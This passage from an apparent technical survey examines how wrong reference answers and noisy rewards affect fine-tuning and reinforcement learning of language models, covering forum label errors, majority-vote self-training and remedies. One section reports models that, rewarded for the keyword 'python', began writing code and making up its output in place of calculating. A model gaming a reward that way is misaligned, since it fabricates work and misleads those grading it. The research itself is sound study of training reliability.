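Smaller experiments gave similar results. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), 50 incorrect solutions worked about as well as 50 correct ones, and *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model solutions with wrong answers can be better training material than human-written solutions. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered solutions scored 50.0 percent on AIME 2025, while one trained on the 421 solutions with correct answers scored 43.3 percent. The gap is two problems out of 30, and the unfiltered set was more than twice as large.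 But the paper also found that filtering removed many of the long attempts at hard problems, and wrong reference answers would also cause a filter to discard such attempts.

None of these experiments quite reproduces the effect of a wrong forum label. The incorrect solutions in Yu and colleagues' set can end in many different answers to the same question, so the student model has no consistent mistake to learn. Filtering against a wrong label keeps only solutions that end in the same wrong answer, which they may reach through the same error.

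Even so, the larger harm to fine-tuning probably comes from the correct solutions and whole questions that a wrong reference answer removes. How much the lost questions matter is unclear. Toshniwal and colleagues gained 10.5 percentage points by going from 1,000 to 6,500 different questions with the same amount of data, but Yu and colleagues found almost no difference between 500 questions with 128 attempts each and 16,000 questions with four attempts each.

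### Inactive and active wrong labels

In reinforcement learning, *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* calls a wrong label inactive if the model never produces that answer and active if it sometimes does. The distinction follows from the way the usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), handles rewards. GRPO samples a group of attempts at each question, gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and scores it as

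(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. The eight attempts at the question about two dice would receive the following scores.

| Stored answer | Matching attempts | Score of each match | Score of each other attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7/36 (correct) | 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 2/9 (active) | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
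| 1/4 (inactive) | 0 | none | 0 |

If the label is 2/9, training pushes the model away from its three correct attempts. If the label is 1/4, all eight attempts get the same reward, so training on them doesn't change the model.

A wrong label can be inactive for many passes through the data and then become active. If a model gives the matching wrong answer 1 percent of the time, that answer will appear at least once in about 8 percent of groups of eight attempts. When only one attempt in a group matches, it scores +2.65, so the rarest matches are reinforced most strongly.

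Mistakes made by forum users are more likely to be active, because models make many of the same ones, such as counting a case twice or stopping after the first root of an equation. Extraction errors are more often inactive, since hardly any model would answer a puzzle with "B and A in a Bacon cipher".

To compare the two kinds of wrong label, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems from DAPO-Math-17K and made between 10 and 90 percent of the labels wrong. For inactive labels, they substituted text the model was unlikely to produce. For active labels, they picked wrong answers from the model's attempts during training, so these labels were not fixed in advance, unlike answers from a forum. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests. Before training, the model scored 24.8 percent.

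| Share of labels wrong | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

With 90 percent inactive labels, the model could learn from only 80 questions, yet it still gained more than 11 points. Active labels led to lower scores at every level, but the difference was less than two points between 30 and 70 percent. The model ended up worse than it started only with 90 percent active labels. The six-point gap at 10 percent is odd, given that raising the share of active labels from 10 to 70 percent lowered the score by only another three points. The paper reports one score per setting and none for entirely correct labels, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

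A rule like Nemotron-Math's, which keeps any forum answer that at least one sample matches, removes inactive errors (wrong answers the model never produces) but keeps active ones (wrong answers it does produce), which do more harm. The rule can also create active errors. If the model cannot reach a correct forum answer, keeping that answer would only waste attempts, but the rule replaces it with a mistake the model often makes. This assumes that the voting model and the model in training make similar mistakes. If the model in training is weaker, it may also produce wrong answers that the voting model never gave in 16 attempts.

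### Correcting labels during training

The same researchers propose a way to repair labels as training goes on, called Online Label Refinement (OLR). They had noticed that early in training, the model's majority-vote answers improve on mislabelled questions about as fast as on correctly labelled ones, because what it learns from the good labels carries over. With half of the labels actively wrong, the majority was right on more than 60 percent of both groups before progress stalled. OLR uses this early improvement in five steps:

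1. On each pass through the data, the model attempts every question eight times, and the program records the majority-vote answer and its vote share.
2. For the first five passes, the original labels determine the rewards.
3. After that, the program fits a straight line to the question's vote shares so far. The slope has to exceed 0.05, which means a rise of more than five percentage points per pass.
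4. The current majority-vote answer also has to be the one that has won most often so far.
5. If both conditions hold, the majority-vote answer determines the rewards for that pass. Otherwise the original label does.

The program repeats these checks on every pass, so it can withdraw a replacement.

| Share of labels wrong | Inactive, with OLR | Active, with OLR |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.9% (+0.4) | 44.0% (+5.8) |
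| 30% | 44.4% (+5.7) | 38.7% (+1.7) |
| 50% | 44.9% (+8.8) | 41.9% (+6.4) |
| 70% | 38.9% (+2.1) | 37.2% (+2.2) |
| 90% | 37.4% (+1.2) | 25.1% (+3.4) |

The average gain was 3.6 points with inactive labels and 3.9 points with active ones. On three tests of general knowledge or subjects other than mathematics, the average gain was 3.3 points with inactive labels and 4.6 points with active ones. When half of the labels were actively wrong, more than 90 percent of the majority-vote answers that met both conditions were right. Dropping either condition lowered that figure by about 20 points.

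These gains depend heavily on the settings. With half of the labels actively wrong, a slope threshold of 0.05 gave 41.9 percent, 0.075 gave 36.8 percent, and 0.025 gave 35.4 percent, which is no better than leaving the labels alone. On the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, OLR added only 1.2 points with active wrong labels and 0.3 with inactive ones. A builder will probably see smaller gains than the headline averages.

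The accompanying theory also assumes that the right answer starts out more likely than the wrong label. It then derives the largest share of wrong labels at which right answers keep gaining ground:

γG₁ / (γG₁ + G₂).

G₁ and G₂ are the average strengths of the updates from correctly and wrongly labelled questions, and γ measures how far learning carries over from one question to another. If G₁ and G₂ are equal and γ is one half, the limit is one third. The starting assumption fails on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong from the beginning. The false answer's vote share can rise steadily, and OLR may then replace a correct label with it.

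### How much accuracy wrong labels cost

Some earlier studies suggested that labels hardly matter. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on labels that were supposedly all wrong. On MATH-500, it scored within 5 points of the same model trained on correct labels. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of those labels and found that 8 were right.

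The labels were the model's own answers that did not match the answer key. Sometimes the key listed only one of several valid answers, and sometimes the program that compared answers with the key missed an equivalent form. Both faults also occur with forum answers.

To obtain labels that were really wrong, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem. A program then removed any supposedly wrong label that matched one of them, and GPT-5 looked for matches the program had missed. The researchers checked 100 of GPT-5's judgments by hand, revised its instructions to cover the errors they found, and repeated the check on new samples. They found no errors in the last 100, so GPT-5's error rate is below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. A mistaken answer in GPT-5 Pro's list does little harm, since at worst it removes a wrong label that could have stayed.

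This process removed 16.4 percent of the labels and left 12,769 problems. That share seems too low given the first sample, because if only 16.4 percent of the labels had been right, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more right ones only about 1 percent of the time. Some correct labels may have remained after the cleaning, in which case training on only wrong labels would do even more damage than the experiment found.

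Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC when trained on the cleaned wrong labels instead of correct ones. The average drop grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10 percent to 9.8 points at 100 percent, and no share was small enough to be harmless.

The correct labels in the earlier data probably explain only part of the disagreement. If the loss rises evenly between those two figures, 16 percent more wrong labels should increase it by about 1.5 points, but the gap on MATH-500 grew by 4 points, from 5 to 9. The first few correct labels may help more than later ones, as the result with 80 usable questions suggests, but differences in the training setup could also matter.

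The apparent robustness also arises because this model can improve without learning any mathematics from the labels. When Zhu and Kang rewarded every attempt that put an answer in a box, right or wrong, the model improved at least as much as it did with the wrong labels. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, add that the test problems were probably in the model's earlier training data. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. A large gain on this test is therefore weak evidence that the training labels were good enough.

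Wrong labels can also do damage that a model's score on one attempt doesn't show. With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong labels scored up to 6.1 points lower than it had before training. Its answers to AIME problems averaged 932 tokens, compared with 1,343 when it was trained on correct labels. The wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, so it earned rewards easily, on average about two and a half times as much as with correct labels, and training gave it little incentive to explore other approaches.

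Human errors in training data also lowered accuracy. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning plain-English questions into database queries. One researcher corrected each faulty example and another checked the correction. They changed 372 of the 600 examples (62 percent). Five models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. The test had also been corrected, so errors in its reference answers could not distort the comparison much.

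If 5 to 15 percent of forum answers are wrong, as estimated earlier, Zhu and Kang's curve implies a loss of roughly one to two points. This is probably an overestimate for an average collection, because all of their wrong labels were mistakes the model had already made, while many forum errors are inactive. It could be an underestimate for the hard questions left after difficulty filtering, where more of the labels are wrong.

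### When errors only slow learning

Much of the remaining evidence for robustness comes from experiments in which the reward is wrong at random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when such errors matter. Let TPR be the share of right answers that earn a reward, FPR the share of wrong answers that earn one, and J the difference TPR − FPR. In a simplified model where every attempt is either right or wrong, GRPO changes the probability p of a wrong answer at the rate

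dp/dt = −η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)².

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. All the other factors are positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear, and errors only slow the process. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, wrong answers replace correct ones.

Rad and colleagues tested this on Python programming tasks by flipping rewards at random. Their model, Qwen2.5-3B, solved about 12.8 percent of the tasks before training.

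| J | Wrong answers rewarded | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change agrees with the theory. Training stopped after two passes with the noisier runs still behind, so it is unknown whether they would eventually catch up. The theory predicts a permanent loss if training also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, as many setups do.

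A fixed wrong label differs from random error because the same answer is always graded the same way. Right answers to that question never earn a reward, so TPR is 0 and J equals −FPR. J is therefore zero if the label is inactive and rewards no answers, and negative if it is active and rewards some wrong ones. Applied to each question separately, the theory predicts that the model unlearns right answers where the label is active, unless learning from other questions makes up for it.

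A rough average for a whole collection is J = 1 − r(1 + m), where r is the share of wrong labels and m is the probability that a wrong answer to a mislabelled question matches the label. If m is 0.3, J reaches zero when 77 percent of the labels are wrong. The experiment with active labels fits this, since the model still improved with 70 percent wrong labels and got worse with 90 percent, but the researchers did not report m. The formula leaves out simple gains such as learning to box an answer, which probably explain why Zhu and Kang's model improved on single attempts even with no correct labels.

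Random errors can do little harm to training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on programming tasks with random errors in up to 20 percent of the rewards and stayed within 1 point of the result without errors. At 30 percent the loss was about 2 points, although they caution that their confidence intervals allow larger losses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025) that reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent without reversals, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were reversed. Gupta and Joshi conclude that these findings are compatible with Zhu and Kang's, because random reversals and labels that repeat a model's own mistakes are different problems.

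They also call for different remedies. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates how often rewards flip and adjusts the updates to correct for this, which raised accuracy in mathematics by up to 6.7 points. Zhu and Kang tried a related correction on data with 50 percent wrong labels and supplied the true error rate. Neither this correction nor four other variants of GRPO reliably helped, and all five stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct labels. An error rate doesn't identify which labels are wrong, so somebody still has to check the answers.

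### Errors that share a pattern

Errors do more damage when they reward a model for the same bad behavior on many questions. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with sums of decimal numbers, where a program can always compute the right answer. They trained two small models, introducing one kind of reward error at a time.

| Reward error | Result |
|---|---|
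| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy stalls early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy falls to almost zero |

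Rewarding the keywords "Certainly" and "python" had different effects because they encouraged different habits. A model can open with "Certainly" and still calculate correctly. But to earn the reward for "python", the models started writing code and making up its output instead of doing the calculation. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depends mainly on how often a habit appears before training and whether attempts with that habit tend to be right or wrong.

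The initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much the errors harmed training. When the program accepted answers that were too high or too low by a certain margin, accuracy stalled. When it accepted errors in only one direction, it made fewer mistakes at the start but did more damage, apparently because the model learned to aim consistently too high or too low. Egashira and colleagues therefore argue that J cannot predict the effect of such errors.

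A model learns no such habit from a single wrong forum answer, since 2/9 earns a reward only on the question about dice. But many forum errors occur because posters give one root and leave the others to the reader, or list the pair (2, 1) without (1, 2). A model trained on many labels of this kind would earn rewards for stopping early, and it could carry that habit over to questions with correct labels. No experiment has tested this on forum answers, but incomplete answers may do more harm than the same number of unrelated errors, so auditors have good reason to record the type of each error as well as the total.

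Egashira and colleagues also tried using the correct reward on some training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to get past most of the stalls, but preventing the collapse required it on every second step. In most cases the models kept the bad habit and learned to combine it with correct answers. A builder could try the same with contest problems that have official answers, but the habit of stopping early would be harder to offset, because an answer that leaves out a root is wrong, while a model that writes "Certainly" can still get the sum right.

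## When a model is trained on its own majority answers

Labels taken from a model's own majority answers change as the model trains, unlike a wrong forum answer, which stays the same throughout training. A program rewards the attempts that match the model's most frequent answer, and the updated model later answers the same question again to produce a new label. Each round therefore makes the winning answer more likely to win again, whether or not it is right.

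The problem is older than language models. Arazo and colleagues called it confirmation bias in a 2020 paper on pseudo-labelling, the practice of training a classifier on its own predictions.

### How a false majority grows

Suppose a model gives a certain false answer 40 percent of the time, the right answer 30 percent of the time, and three other wrong answers 10 percent of the time each. The false answer wins the vote, so GRPO scores each attempt that matches it at +1.22 and every other attempt at −0.82. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how such scores change each answer's probability. For a large group of attempts and a step size of 1, the formula multiplies each answer's share by e^(share × score) and then rescales the shares to total 100 percent. In the first round, before rescaling, it multiplies the false answer's share by 1.63 and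 the right answer's by 0.78.

| Round | False majority | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 56.1% | 20.2% | 23.7% |
| 2 | 70.9% | 12.4% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 81.4% | 7.4% | 11.2% |
| 5 | 91.6% | 3.1% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 97.7% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

Real training takes much smaller steps and needs many more rounds. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is right, so if the answer that starts at 40 percent were correct, the same figures would describe a model learning to give the right answer almost every time.

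When each vote uses few samples, chance can decide the early votes. In a simulation by Hwang and colleagues with two close leading answers and eight samples per vote, the runner-up took over in 30 percent of runs. Smaller training steps make the initial leader more likely to win. Hwang and colleagues also trained three models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95 percent. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later switched to another answer, so a remedy has to work early. Their theory covers single-letter answers, and long worked solutions may behave less predictably.

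### When teacher labels become a loop

If 15 percent of a teacher's labels are false, a student may copy those mistakes, but the share of false labels stays at 15 percent throughout training. When a model trains on its own majority answers, training changes the later labels, so the share of false ones can fall as the model improves, or rise as false answers overtake correct ones that had only a narrow majority.

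Teacher-student training becomes a loop when a student, or a model trained on its output, produces the next round of labels. This can happen unplanned, for example when one developer trains a model on a public dataset and another uses that model to label a new version of the same questions. Gold answers or calculations by a program add outside information to the loop. A teacher from another developer adds less, because accurate models from different developers share many of their mistakes.

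### Gains without labels

Zuo and colleagues applied the loop to language models in 2025 and called it test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). The model trains on a test's questions, without the answers, and then takes the test. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) summarise the results in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. TTRL raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 from 35.3 to 65.0 percent, and that of the 1.5-billion-parameter version from 28.5 to 51.0 percent. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the larger model's 64-sample vote rose from 66.4 to 85.2 percent. Even its single attempts became more accurate than the original vote, so the model had learned more than to give its old majority answer at the first attempt.

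Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, compared this with training on gold answers to the same questions, using Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | Before training | Trained on its own votes | Trained on gold answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |

On MATH-500, training on majority-vote answers produced 67 percent of the gain from training on gold answers, compared with 39 percent on AMC and 26 percent on AIME. The gold results are a ceiling rather than a fair measure of mathematical skill, because a model repeatedly rewarded for the answers to 30 AIME problems can memorise them.

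Some of the gain from voting doesn't depend on the labels being right. Liao and colleagues used TTRL to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024 alone. About four in five of the model's majority answers were wrong before training, yet its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.7 to 65.5 percent. The model may have learned to finish its solutions within the length limit and put its answers in a box, but it cannot have learned the answers to MATH-500 by training on AIME 2024.

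Many attempts get the correct reward even when the label is false. An attempt that is wrong and differs from the false label gets a reward of zero, as it would with the right label. Zuo and colleagues called this a "lucky hit". Suppose 6 of 32 attempts give the false majority answer, 3 give the right answer and the other 23 are wrong in other ways. Those 23 attempts, or 72 percent, still get the correct reward.

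When the majority answer is false, an attempt gets the correct reward only if it gives a different wrong answer. These lucky hits therefore depend on the model's mistakes being scattered. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a question on which 18 of 32 attempts agree on a false answer, 10 are right and 4 give other wrong answers. Only those 4 get the correct reward. In the example above of a growing false majority, the share of correct rewards falls from 30 percent to 1.5 percent over ten rounds because the other wrong answers become rare.

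A high share of correct rewards can also hide a lack of progress. Shen and colleagues checked the rewards during a TTRL run on MATH-500 and found that 94.7 percent were correct at the beginning and 94.2 percent at the end. By then, 82 percent of the reward errors were rewards for wrong answers. *From the Inside Out* treats lucky hits as a cause of TTRL's limited gains rather than as useful negative feedback. In its AIME run, agreement among the model's answers rose much faster than it did in training with gold answers, and accuracy levelled off soon after agreement reached its limit.

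### Runs that collapsed

Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME 2025. Its accuracy fell from only 0.8 percent to zero as its answers came to agree almost entirely on false ones. On the mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, TTRL lowered the same model's accuracy from 39.5 to 10.9 percent.

Wang and colleagues tested five models on six sets of questions. TTRL collapsed before the end of training in 3 of the 30 combinations, while RENT, which rewards confidence instead of agreement, collapsed in 11. The largest model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, improved with TTRL on all six sets. Stronger models seem to be safer, but size doesn't guarantee stable training. In *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached at most 14.5 percent with TTRL on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, before its accuracy fell.

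Wilson and colleagues cite two earlier papers on such failures. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025) describes runs that improved and then collapsed. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al., 2026) argues that these rewards can reinforce a model's existing preferences whether or not they are correct. A developer without gold answers cannot easily tell when the decline begins, because the reward keeps rising. Wang and colleagues therefore report accuracy at the end of training rather than at each run's best point.

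A model can also start giving the same answer to every question. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why this happens only when training covers many questions. The model gradually settles on a separate answer to each question, which takes longer when there are more questions. But a small change that affects all the questions at once can grow at a rate that doesn't depend on their number, so with enough questions it outpaces the separate changes. In experiments with a small model, Ding prevented the collapse by removing this shared direction of change from training, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

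Such an explanation isn't necessary for the AIME 2025 run. It had only 30 questions and almost no correct labels, so accuracy would reach zero if the model simply settled on a separate false answer for each question.

### Comparing majority and gold updates

Wilson and colleagues found that false majorities hardly change the direction of training at any one step. GRPO sums the updates from all the questions in a batch and applies the total to parameters that the questions share. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own label accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. False labels therefore affect training only to the extent that they push the model in the same direction as one another.

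To test this, the researchers sampled 16 attempts per question from five models. For each attempt they calculated a gradient, the list of parameter changes that would make the attempt more likely, and compressed it to 65,536 numbers. They combined these gradients into two updates, one using rewards from the majority vote and the other using rewards from gold answers. They compared the updates by their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

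Even two gold updates have a cosine well below 1 if they come from different questions, because most of each gradient is specific to its question. Wilson and colleagues corrected for this by splitting the questions into two halves and calculating

X / √(YZ).

X is the cosine between the majority update from one half and the gold update from the other. Y is the cosine between the two halves' gold updates, and Z is the cosine between their majority updates. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, X/√(YZ) is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1.

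| Model | Gold and gold (Y) | Majority and gold (X) | Corrected cosine | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 | 0.988–1.006 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 | 0.965–1.043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 | 0.968–1.021 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 | 0.921–1.072 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 | 0.940–1.073 |

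The estimates above 1 are due to sampling error. The evidence is strongest for the smallest Qwen model. For the smaller Llama model, the interval includes a cosine of 0.92, an angle of about 23 degrees.

In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong for 76 questions. The update based on majority votes still made right answers more likely on 82 percent of them, because the model learned from the other questions in the batch.

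The result follows from the way unrelated errors add up. Let ε be the share of false labels, B the number of questions in a batch, ρ the average cosine between the gold gradients of different questions, and ρₑ the same average for the errors that false labels introduce. If each error is about as large as a gold gradient, the size of the misdirected part of the update relative to the gold update, R, is given by

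R² = ε(1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ).

Suppose half the labels are false and ρ is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated (ρₑ = 0), increasing the batch from 256 to 4,096 questions removes most of the error, lowering R from 0.29 to 0.08. But if the errors are as closely related as the gold gradients, most of the error remains in the larger batch, and R only falls from 0.54 to 0.50.

For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine similarity between gold gradients was 0.022 on questions with a correct majority and 0.007 on questions with a wrong majority. Between gradients for errors, it was at most 0.0004, no higher than a random reward would produce.

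Wilson and colleagues also introduced errors on purpose by reversing the rewards for some of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's attempts. In one version they chose the attempts at random. In the other they rejected the longest correct attempts and accepted the shortest wrong ones, so the errors favoured short solutions on every question.

| Rewards reversed | Corrected cosine, random errors | Corrected cosine, errors by length |
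|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

With 30 percent of the rewards reversed according to length, the update pointed slightly away from the gold update. Random errors left the expected direction unchanged, although at 30 percent the estimate was too noisy for a confidence interval. Reversing a fraction ε of the rewards at random also shrinks the expected update to (1 − 2ε) times the gold update, so at 30 percent it is only 40 percent as large.

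### Why gold training still ended ahead

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions in the same order, once with majority votes and once with gold answers. After 20 steps, the accuracy of its 64-sample vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7 to 77.2 percent with majority training and to 84.5 percent with gold training. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 23.7 and 26.2 points, respectively. Training on votes therefore improved single attempts nearly as much as training on gold answers, but it did much less to improve the majority answer, which is what a dataset builder would store.

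The majority answers improved somewhat. Of 66 very hard MATH-500 problems on which the original majority was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training on votes, about three times the rate expected from drawing new samples. Only 3 of 68 correct majorities became wrong. None of these problems was deliberately included in the training set, so the improvement came from learning on other questions.

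A small bias that persists from step to step may explain part of the gap. The average cosine similarity between the errors at different steps was 0.03, far below the 0.40 for gold gradients but above the 0.001 for a random reward. The errors therefore accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap.

The labels also have to be renewed as the model changes. After 20 steps, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the model's attempts with majority answers from the original, untrained model. These older labels were nearly as accurate as the current model's votes (33 percent correct compared with 35 percent), but they delivered only 63 percent of the gold update, compared with 98 percent for the current votes. Freezing the labels therefore stops the feedback loop but loses much of the benefit.

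These results come from short training runs of one model, two for each kind of reward. Each run lasted 26 steps of 256 questions, or 6,656 questions from a collection of 29,000, so few questions can have come up more than once, and the model had little opportunity to train repeatedly on the same false answer. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, made 240 passes over the 30 questions of AIME 2025, in batches of only 24. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the direction that the gold gradients share outweighs their question-specific parts only in batches of at least about 37 to 50 questions.

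The main comparison also leaves out questions on which the attempts were all correct or all wrong, because these produce no gold update. It covered 164 of 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base. With all 256 included, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, but the misdirected part of the batch's update grew from 43 to 75 percent of the gold update's size. Forum collections filtered for difficulty contain many questions that a model never solves, so false labels could do more damage there.

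### Errors that questions share

Wilson and colleagues expect self-labels to fail where the same misconception affects many questions. They did not test forum answers, but their results suggest that forum errors are likely to matter most when one cause produces many false labels. A poster's arithmetic slip or an answer taken from the wrong line of a reply affects one question and probably has little in common with other errors, so it is more likely to average out harmlessly.

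A model's wrong majority answers on different questions can share a cause, such as a convention. If a model always excludes zero from the natural numbers, its majority answer may be wrong on every question whose author included zero, and training on those wrong answers rewards the same assumption each time. Misreadings can have the same effect, for example when a model routinely counts rotated arrangements as different or ignores the condition that the unknowns must be integers. So can a common reasoning mistake, such as treating dependent events as independent.

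How a builder collects and compares answers can also create shared errors. OpenMathReasoning's cut-off for long solutions resembles the length rule that turned the update away from gold, but its effect is probably much weaker because it affects only solutions over the limit. An answer judge that rejects every answer in a certain form would favour the other forms on all questions. Training on converted proof problems that have no valid answer rewards a model for giving one anyway.

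A builder could measure this on contest problems by comparing the updates from forum, majority-vote and official answers. The size of the errors and the direction they share matter as well as the average cosine between them. Wilson and colleagues also tested a reward model, a separate model that scores solutions. Its errors were more closely related than those from the length rule, but its corrected cosine was still 0.982. An easier check is to look for recurring causes in the auditors' records.

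### Abstaining from weak majorities

The simplest remedy is to give no reward when the vote is close. Yan and colleagues accept a majority answer only if it has at least 37.5 percent of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 points. In the example of the growing false majority, this rule would reject the label at first, because the false answer has 40 percent of the votes but leads by only 10 points. After one round of training without the rule, the false answer would lead by 36 points and pass, so a builder needs to use the rule from the start.

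Yan and colleagues argue that weak majorities are especially harmful because GRPO gives high scores to the few responses that match them. When the majority answer has 6 of 32 votes, each matching response scores +2.08, compared with +0.88 when it has 18. But a weak majority also has fewer matching responses to reinforce, so by the formula from Hwang and colleagues, the total push is 0.39 for the weak majority and 0.50 for the strong one. Weak majorities are also more often false, which is the better reason to abstain.

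The complete method also penalises answers that are both rare and uncertain. With 32 samples per vote, it reached 8.4 percent on AIME 2025 with Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 2.6 percent for TTRL, and 26.9 percent with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 16.8 percent. On Minerva, the larger model reached 41.6 percent and did not deteriorate as it did under TTRL.

Abstaining alone does not account for these gains. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B when Yan and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time.

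| Method | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 2.6% | 39.4% |
| Complete method | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| Without abstaining | 3.9% | 41.8% |
| Without penalties for rare, uncertain answers | 1.2% | 37.7% |

Without the penalties, the method did worse than ordinary voting, probably because it left too little for the model to learn from. The smaller model also did worse on Minerva, scoring 29.5 percent compared with 31.6 for TTRL. Yan and colleagues attribute this to too many abstentions, because the model's correct answers were split among different roundings and equivalent forms.

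No threshold can catch a false answer that wins by a large margin, so that kind of error calls for outside information.

### Checking votes with tools

Liao and colleagues added such information by training on majority votes in which program-confirmed answers counted for more. A second model wrote the checking programs, and counting each confirmed attempt as five votes worked best. Compared with ordinary TTRL, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.8 to 20.8 percent on AIME 2024, from 48.9 to 50.9 percent on AMC and from 73.0 to 74.6 percent on MATH-500. It did better than TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and test.

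The checks corrected only some of the false labels. They changed the majority answer on 5.4 percent of AIME questions, or one or two of the 30, although most of the original majority answers were false. Because the checking model was right only about 73 percent of the time, giving confirmed attempts extra votes worked better than discarding every unconfirmed one.

A model can check its own solutions, but the benefit varies. Self-checking raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.8 to only 16.7 percent. For Qwen3-4B, it worked almost as well as a separate checker (39.8 versus 40.0 percent). Letting the model use tools while solving the problems, then taking an ordinary vote, lowered accuracy. Liao and colleagues think tool-use mistakes added noise to the vote.

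Tools help most when they can test an answer exactly. Liao and colleagues also trained a small model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model solved 52.1 percent of them before training. TTRL lowered this to 48.6 percent, but when a logic solver checked the answers, accuracy rose to 78.5 percent. A program can test whether a proposed solution satisfies every statement in such a puzzle, but many forum questions have no comparable test.

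### Anchoring with some gold answers

A small set of gold answers can improve the labels for a larger collection. Shen and colleagues used such a set to train a separate checking model, giving extra weight to false majorities and correct minority answers. They then froze the checker so that it could not drift along with the model it was checking. For each new question, the checker assesses the most frequent answer. If it rejects that answer, it assesses the second most frequent. If it rejects both, the model receives no reward for that question.

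One experiment used 130 MATH-500 questions to develop the checker and the other 370 to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On the same 92,160 attempts, the checker reduced the number of incorrect reward decisions from 5,100 with majority voting to 3,365. It removed 73 percent of the rewards for wrong answers and rewarded 97.9 percent as many correct attempts as the vote did. Final accuracy with the checker was 70.5 percent, close to the 70.9 percent from training on gold answers, but ordinary voting also came close, at 69.6 percent.

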